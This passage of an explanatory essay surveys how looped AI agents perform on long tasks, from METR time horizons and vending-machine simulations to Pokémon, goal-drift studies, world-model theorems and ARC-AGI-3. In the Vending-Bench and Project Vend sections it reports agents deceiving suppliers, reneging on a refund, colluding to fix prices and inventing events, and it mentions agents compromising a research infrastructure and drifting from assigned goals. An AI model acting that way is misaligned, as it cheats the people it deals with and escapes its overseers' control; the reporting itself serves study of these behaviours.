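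All of these models are small by commercial standards, and the October study tested base models, which had not had the later training that rewards correct solutions. Such training might teach a text-only model to track blocks and routes by writing out each step, which would shrink the advantage of pictures. It might equally help a multimodal model use what it had learned better. The ratio of visual data to text could also matter. Tong and colleagues estimate that, in conventional models, the ideal ratio grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. Their models learned to generate images, so the figure may not apply here, but it is a reason to doubt that one ratio suits models of every size.

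The October study also used only still images, and its models didn't act on the scenes they saw. It therefore can't show what a system would gain from acting, as the babies in LeCun's example do when they throw their toys.

### Seeing compared with reading in the leading models

Training on images does not guarantee that a model will perceive them reliably. Leading commercial models have had far more visual training than any model in these experiments, yet they still misread pictures in ways a child would notice.

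Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 544 simple questions. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries.

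The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Passing a family required sixteen correct answers in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would pass about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families. The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could solve these problems, but not every time.

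Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% involved miscounting objects. These shares are partly due to the mix of questions, since 316 include an image and 228 are only text. Even so, the error rate was at least about twice as high on the questions with images.

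Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But the selection doesn't explain the whole weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that researchers should confirm that people can solve a visual question, regardless of how models do on it. Its 2,876 questions, which range from reading text in pictures to following moving objects, also exposed consistent weaknesses in multimodal models.

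Reasoning for longer before answering has greatly improved models in mathematics and programming, but in Kelly and colleagues' tests it helped far less with visual questions than with text. One likely reason is that a model can reread a sentence and check each step of an argument, but if it has misjudged which mug in an image the steam is rising from, further reasoning starts from the same mistake. For a looped model that works on a computer, a written list of the buttons on a page may therefore be a safer input than a screenshot, if the list is complete.

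## How looped models behave over long periods

If a looped model miscounts coffee mugs, the error enters the record that the model reads on every later call, whereas the same error in an exam would lose it one mark. A job that lasts several days can involve thousands of calls, so the model has to cope with its own mistakes, track what it has done and keep pursuing the same goal.

### How errors add up

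Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps don't affect one another, and one wrong step ruins the task. The probability of finishing n steps is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. In 2023, LeCun applied the same calculation to tokens instead of steps to argue that long answers from language models tend to go wrong.

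But an agent in a loop usually sees the results of its actions. Say it is correcting the prices on a shop's website, gets one page in a hundred wrong, and looks at each page after saving it. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes:

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))ⁿ

| Pages | No errors repaired | 9 in 10 repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
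| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

If the agent catches nine errors in ten, it can do ten times as many pages at the same risk, even though it types prices no more accurately. This is one reason looped models do well at programming, where a failed test or error message exposes many mistakes at once.

The second formula is still too simple. It assumes that every error can be undone, which is false if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or paid the wrong supplier. It also assumes that errors are independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and asked them only to keep a running total. Models made more mistakes when the record already contained their own mistakes. This was also true of larger models, but largely not of models that reasoned before each answer.

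On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

### Measuring a task by how long people need

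*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the usual measure of how long a task a model can manage. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for eight hours.

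METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time people need to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

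METR's results also contradict the idea of a fixed error rate per step. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them. At this length, models fail more often because of something particular to the task than because of bad luck along the way.

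Time horizons have grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was at about five hours then, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve. The newer estimate was also less certain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to separate the best models, and by May METR was calling estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

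METR responded with a harder set of tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used for an update on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold in a year.

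The speed of progress in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Neither the trend nor the horizons cover work that a computer cannot mark.

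The November update did include some of that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Long tasks at work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which ordinary work rarely has. Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI, it estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed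 what they delegated during those months, so some of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

Agents' success rates varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference software, which runs a finished model. Monitoring can go on for days, but each check is much like the last, whereas a change to a large program may depend on decisions made months ago. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement in research. An earlier OpenAI report, summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

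A model that manages a week-long task half the time on METR's tests might be expected to do better than 46% on an afternoon's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes much of this gap. Comparing the same models at a success rate of 80%, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The ratios are shaky, because Naam inferred the METR values from a separate index of benchmark scores. The direction of the difference is believable, though, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that its human times are those of a newcomer, not of someone who knows the project. Epoch AI, a research group, found something similar when it tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026)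 reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Very long jobs can nevertheless succeed if the goal is exact. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Claude did the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so this was not an independent test. Translation is also unusually well suited to a loop because the old program defines what the new one should do. Running both exposes differences that would be hard to find by reading the code, but there is no similar way to check whether Bun should be rewritten at all.

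### Running a shop

A shop owner has to order stock before it runs out, remember what is on its way and resist bad deals, day after day. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs turned this work into a simulation called *Vending-Bench*. A looped model starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays a $2 daily fee, emails suppliers and sets prices. It receives everything as text and sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but can save notes and search them.

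Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 across five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, however, it sold nothing and ended with less money than it started with. It acted as if an order had arrived while the delivery was still on its way, so its attempt to stock the machine failed. Instead of waiting, it treated the business as having collapsed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime.

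Breakdowns did not cluster around the moment when the context window filled up, which suggests that poor memory was not the cause. The model had access to the delivery date, but it misread its situation once and then interpreted each new event in light of that mistake. The simple formula leaves out this kind of error.

Later models rarely broke down like this. In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version in which the model runs the machine for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make around $63,000. The failures also changed. Opus 4.6 pursued its goal for the whole year, but it was willing to cheat. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers about its other offers, and agreed with competing agents to fix prices.

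In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested a model in a real shop. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, while people did the physical work. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, but its funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

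It also wrote as if it were a person with a body. At the end of March it described a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what caused this.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly made money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, appointed chief executive to impose discipline, helped less because it approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Claudius also nearly agreed to a contract for future deliveries of onions before someone pointed out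 that a 1958 US law bans such deals.

Better vision would have prevented almost none of these problems. Records and checklists compensated fairly well for the model's weak memory. Its poor judgement was harder to correct from outside, and customers who enjoyed fooling the model running the shop quickly found its weaknesses.

### Playing Pokémon

Vision matters more in games that last for hundreds of hours. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 children's game. The model received screenshots and pressed buttons. It earned three of the eight badges a player needs and spent about three days in one cave. David Hershey, the engineer who built the setup, thought the model reasoned well about battles but was poor at interpreting the blocky pictures.

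Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, *Pokémon Blue*, that May, in a project by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer. The first complete run took 813 hours, and a second, with an improved harness, took about half as long. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes what went wrong, and the problems had different causes.

| What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| The model could not reliably use the raw picture, so the harness read the map out of the game's memory and supplied it as text | Seeing |
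| False statements about the game got into the model's summaries and lists of goals, and it pursued impossible aims for long stretches | Memory |
| It spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game | Knowledge from training, which it trusted over what it found |
| With its team badly hurt, it fixed on escaping and stopped using a route-finding tool it had relied on | Judgement |
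| Once the history passed about 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans | Memory and judgement together |

Zhang also tried removing the pictures, and the model played about as well from the text alone. This is weak evidence about what a model with good vision could do, but it shows that a looped system can finish a long visual game from text, provided that somebody has built software to describe the game in writing. GPT-5 completed *Pokémon Red* in August 2025 in about 6,500 steps, roughly a third as many as OpenAI's earlier model o3. Most of the harness stayed the same, so the improvement came largely from the model.

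### Keeping to a goal

An agent playing *Pokémon* always has a next badge to aim for, and nobody argues for a different goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues tested how looped models behave when they are given one goal and then pushed towards another. The models ran a simulated investment fund, and the pressure came from sources such as messages from simulated colleagues or a period in which the agent had to work for something else first. Drift could show in what an agent bought or in what it failed to sell.

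Every model drifted from its goal to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy the pattern of earlier actions. For example, an agent that had bought the same kind of share forty times tended to buy it again, regardless of its instructions.

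*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly kept to their original goal even under deliberate pressure. But many drifted when they were started with the transcript of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models in the study, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for systems that switch models in the middle of a job. It also complicates the claim that a goal belongs to the model, because a looped model's goals come partly from its instructions and partly from the record of earlier actions, even if another model took those actions.

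A model can stick to its goal and still behave badly, as the refund in *Vending-Bench* shows. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In September 2025, Szeider ran six models in the ten-cycle loop described earlier, with instructions that contained no aim. None of them wandered, though one might expect a model that takes its aims from its instructions to wander or do little when given none. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

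| Model | Produced something | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one o3 run from the first column, the model took up a research project that nobody had asked for. It chose ant colonies as its topic, and by the fifth cycle it had proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes. It worked out the mathematics for a case with two routes and wrote a program to test the idea. It had no way to run the program, so it went through the code by hand and found four bugs.

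In the second pattern, a Gemini model tested whether it could predict its own actions. It wrote that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. It then wrote that reading its notes first had been true to its nature, which undermined the test, and switched to predicting broader categories of action.

The Opus runs turned to philosophy immediately. One began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one by one, and applied it to its own identity. It then moved on to Gödel's theorems. The operator told it that the connection was weak, and it agreed and wrote that it had been drawn to an attractive analogy.

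The prompt partly shaped this behavior. It described the model as an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles, and instructed it to choose what to explore. In the o3 run, the model set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", nearly repeating the prompt's wording. The models had only a memory and a way to message the operator, so they could do little except write, and a prompt about existing in cycles gave them an obvious subject. The operator also influenced the runs. Sonnet and Opus, which wrote more about themselves, sent the operator about eight messages per run, while o3 sent fewer than one. In one run, the operator told Opus that their exchange could not go on forever, "since I'm mortal", and Opus then wrote at length about finitude.

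None of this explains why models that received the same prompt behaved so differently. If each model had picked one of the three patterns at random in each run, there would be only about a 2% chance that three or more models would repeat the same pattern in all their runs. Szeider's low-randomness settings make repetition more likely, but Grok had the lowest setting and still produced all three patterns. The differences probably come from training, with OpenAI's models, for example, seeming to treat unscheduled time as a project to manage.

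Szeider also gave each model the history of a run, either its own or another model's, and asked it to rate how much experience it had on a scale from 1 to 10. Grok rated itself 1 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued Sonnet's. The rating depended on the history as much as on the model, as in the tests of goal drift.

No run produced a request for more abilities or an attempt to continue past its end. Ten cycles with almost no tools gave little opportunity for either, so this is weak evidence about what an agent would do with a month and an internet connection. Longer observations in a different setup showed behavior similar to the Opus runs. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely for 30 turns, the conversation nearly always turned to consciousness and often ended in expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity. Anthropic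 found something similar in a working business during the second phase of Project Vend, when Claudius and its chief executive sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

### What carries over from one run to the next

After a month in the shop, Claudius had the same weights as on its first day, and whatever it had learned was in its files. If a wholesaler promises delivery in two days but always takes four, a looped model can write that down. The note will help with the next order if the harness finds it among perhaps thousands of others, it fits into the prompt, and the model acts on it. Claudius's decision about discounts seems to have failed at the last of these steps.

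Changing the weights avoids the search. A person who has been let down by the wholesaler ten times orders earlier without looking anything up, and is also a little warier of the next wholesaler's promises. Training can likewise extend a lesson to cases that nobody wrote down. It can also damage what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write training material from passages it was given and then train on that material. Its accuracy on questions about a passage that was no longer in its input rose from 33% to 47%. As it trained on more passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

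Notes are practical because their owner can read, correct and delete them, and can keep them when changing models. Notes can also be programs. Voyager, a 2023 system that played *Minecraft* with a text-only version of GPT-4, saved each thing it learned to do as a small program and reused these programs to build harder ones. It found over three times as many kinds of items as earlier systems, without any change to its weights. A stored program is much closer to a skill than a reminder is, at least for skills that can be written as code, which may not include physical ones such as judging how hard to squeeze an egg.

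Some products update their model's weights based on use. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was retraining its autocomplete model every couple of hours, using data on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. This answers part of Sutton's objection that models do not learn from what happens next. But the data came from all the editor's users and trained one shared model, so no single agent was learning from its own experience.

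Agents that each retrain themselves as they work are still mostly a research project in late 2026, and commercial agents such as OpenClaw still rely on files. One reason is cost. A company can serve thousands of customers from one set of weights, but if each customer's agent retrained itself, the company would have to store and run a separate version for each. Another reason is safety, because developers test a model before releasing it, and an agent that had changed its own weights for a month would no longer be the model they tested.

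## Planning and internal models of the world

Planning means working out what various actions would lead to before choosing one. For example, a note that a wholesaler takes four days to deliver helps a continuously running language model only if the model can work out when to order. Planning seems to require a world model that can predict the results of actions. Brooks disagreed, arguing that a robot doesn't need a world model because it can always check the world itself.

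If planning does need a world model, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains how a language model could learn one from text, although text might be a poor source. For example, in the sentence "The shelf was full, so she moved two boxes to the floor, and the new one fitted", a model practises choosing an action when it predicts the words about moving the boxes, and practises predicting the result when it predicts that the new box fitted. If a text gives the result before the cause, the model practises inferring what someone did. Zhu suggests that a network may therefore learn how the world responds to actions even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

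### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. The proof depends on how they define an environment, a goal and a good agent.

An environment has a finite number of states and actions, and a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent always sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.

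A goal consists of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or at some later time. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to do it.

A good agent does nearly as well as the best possible one. It has a failure rate of δ, which plays the part of what theorists call regret, if for every goal up to a given depth:

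P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues then show how to extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a command to connect to a server works with probability 0.7. An outsider who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal that involves ten attempts to connect. If the agent's first action is A, it achieves the goal only if at most k attempts work, and if its first action is B, only if more than k work. The agent can't affect whether the attempts work, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome.

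When k is 6, the probability of more than six successes is about 65%, so the best choice is B. When k is 7, the probability of at most seven successes is about 62%, so the best choice is A. The outsider raises k one step at a time and sees the agent switch to A at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The outsider needs only the agent's choices for this, not a stated probability or access to the agent's internals. By repeating the process for every action and every pair of states, the outsider gets a model of the whole environment.

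An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If δ were 0.5, the agent could choose A when k is 6, because a 35% chance is more than half of 65%. If δ were 0.1, it could not. The general limit on the error is:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals. A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the limit at depth 21 is √(0.42/18), or about 0.15. At depth 2,001, which allows a thousand attempts, the limit is √(0.42/1,800), or about 0.015.

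| Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 21 | Largest error at depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping a disk, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at goal depth 2,001 could treat the accident as impossible, because the limit on its model's error is also about one in a thousand.

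The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the result of its next action. If one button opens a door with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the agent should press the first. It should do the same if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind put no useful limit on any single probability. The theorem can still apply to a language model that picks one token at a time, because it concerns what an agent's choices achieve. A looped model that reliably reaches distant goals is not short-sighted in the relevant sense.

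Doing well at every goal is very demanding, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This makes it plausible that good average performance is enough to recover the probabilities, at least in small environments.

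### Agents that toss coins or can't see everything

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and they rarely see the full state of their environment. The original theorem covers neither case, but Cifuentes (2026) extends it to both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that act randomly, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that decided every bet by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. An agent with a failure rate below one half has to favour the likelier side whenever the difference is large, so the outsider can find where its preference changes. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals with a huge number.

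The result about partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state. The result might be false if slowness were penalized or if the goals were about what the agent observes. With goals about observations, an agent that could tell nothing apart would not need to know the underlying world at all.

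This last caveat matters for a text-only model that directs work in a kitchen. The model needs to know how soup behaves if people judge it by whether the soup is good, but if it only has to obtain a message saying that the soup is good, knowing how such messages are produced could be enough.

### What the theorem implies for looped models

The theorem counts against Brooks's view if an agent has to be general. A robot with a few fixed reactions can do without a world model, but a system that reaches many distant goals has to encode how its environment responds, even if no programmer gave it a separate component for that.

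A successful agent encodes a model only of the environment in which it succeeds. A looped model that completes long programming tasks must, roughly speaking, have a good model of what happens when someone edits a file or runs a test. Its success doesn't show that it can predict what happens when someone handles a pan. To show that text is enough for a general agent, someone would therefore also have to show that a text-only model succeeds in physical surroundings, which the theorem does not establish.

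The theorem also doesn't depend on whether an agent learned from photographs, its own mistakes or a manual. People who accept the proof can therefore still disagree about whether text leaves out too much for text-only systems to achieve physical goals.

An agent can also have a world model in this sense without using it. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal would pass the test, since an outsider could extract all the probabilities from it, even though the table doesn't think ahead. Richens and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the agent's choices. Other experiments have looked for that information inside the network.

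### A board the network never saw

An early demonstration used Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. Each move was just a token, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of about 0.01%.

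Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict Othello moves had learned to track the board or only a mass of rules about which moves tend to follow which. They fitted probes to its internal activity and could read off the contents of each square with an error rate of under 2%. They then altered the activity as if one disc had changed colour, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This second step matters more because it shows that the network used the information. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour.

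Richens and colleagues would call this a representation of the state, which falls short of what they mean by a world model. But the network had to update its representation after every move, so it had also learned how moves change the board. Othello is an easy case because its rules are exact and a list of moves is enough to reconstruct the board, whereas a written account of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in the kitchen.

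A network can also succeed on ordinary examples with a bad internal model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but their answers implied a street map with impossible streets, some of which ran over others. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the networks did well on typical trips, not on every goal one could set in the city.

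### Planning problems with the words changed

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that language models mostly retrieve plans that resemble ones in their training text. With Karthik Valmeekam and others, he built PlanBench, a test that includes block-stacking problems and a disguised version of the same problems, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The disguised version gives the rules in full and keeps their structure, so a conventional planning program does equally well on both.

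GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems, and no language model of its generation solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Kambhampati concluded that such models can't plan by themselves but can suggest plans for a separate program to check.

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before it answered, did much better than earlier models, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words still lowered every model's score, though by less than in the earlier tests.

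These results don't support the claim that language models can't plan, at least for models that reason before answering. But the remaining drop suggests that their planning depends partly on familiar words. People would probably also find it harder to "overcome" a block than to stack one, so some drop is compatible with real planning. A looped model can also write the problem in a formal language and run a planner on it. Solving the problem this way would be a success for the whole system, but weaker evidence about the network's own ability.

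### Games without instructions

Both versions of PlanBench state the rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, does not. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, such as arrow keys or clicks. The player has to discover what the objects are, what the keys do and what completes a level. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player that relies on long trial and error scores poorly.

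In a run logged in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a program first turned the grid into a map of numbered objects and gave the model some guesses about them. The model spent six turns only reading, then pressed one key. A square of 25 cells moved up one tile, and a bar elsewhere lost two cells. This confirmed that the square was the player and that the bar showed how many moves remained.

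ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports very low initial scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, several models were close to the maximum score. The middle column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the last from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Score on ARC Prize's results page | Score in the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
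| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The scores of 100% and 97.5% come from a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Loss of memory had caused much of what looked like a failure to plan.

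The models also need surprisingly little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with the typical person who completed each level in tests of about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to use fewer actions than the models.

Astra's notes contain something close to an explicit world model. In one game, it recorded its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced, and it wrote planned moves in a shorthand it invented for the game. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system that requires this method. The agent writes code to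 predict the result of each action, corrects the code when a prediction fails, and searches for a plan once it treats the code as reliable. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the 25 public games with this system. Its 0.43% score came from a different set of games, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The language model writes these world models during the game, from the results of its own actions, and they are not stored in its weights. This is stronger evidence against Sutton's view than a model trying something else after an error message. Retrieval is a poor explanation for them because the rules of a new game are not in the training text, though general knowledge of games surely helps.

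### The same games as text and as pictures

ARC Prize's standard software presents each grid as text, a long series of numbers that stand for colours. *VISTA* (2026) gives the model an image instead.

| Format | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | Semi-private set | 99.9% |
| Text | *VISTA*'s model in the official setup | 25 public games | 40.68% |
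| Images | *VISTA*'s model in *VISTA* | 25 public games | Perfect or nearly so |

The jump from 40.68% to a nearly perfect score may not be due to the images, because *VISTA* also keeps one continuous conversation and gives the model two files for notes, and changes to memory alone had greatly raised other models' scores. The first row shows that text can be enough, and *VISTA* shows that images can be too and that a model doesn't have to write its world model as a program.

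How a system prepares the input seems to matter more than the format it uses. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on these games. A model that receives 4,096 numbers must first work out which of them form an object. The map of numbered objects is also text, but it already groups the numbers into objects.

The games are much simpler than a kitchen. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their outcomes certain. The model also can't accidentally drop an object, and the game doesn't change while the model thinks. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

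### Moving a cup in words and in predictions

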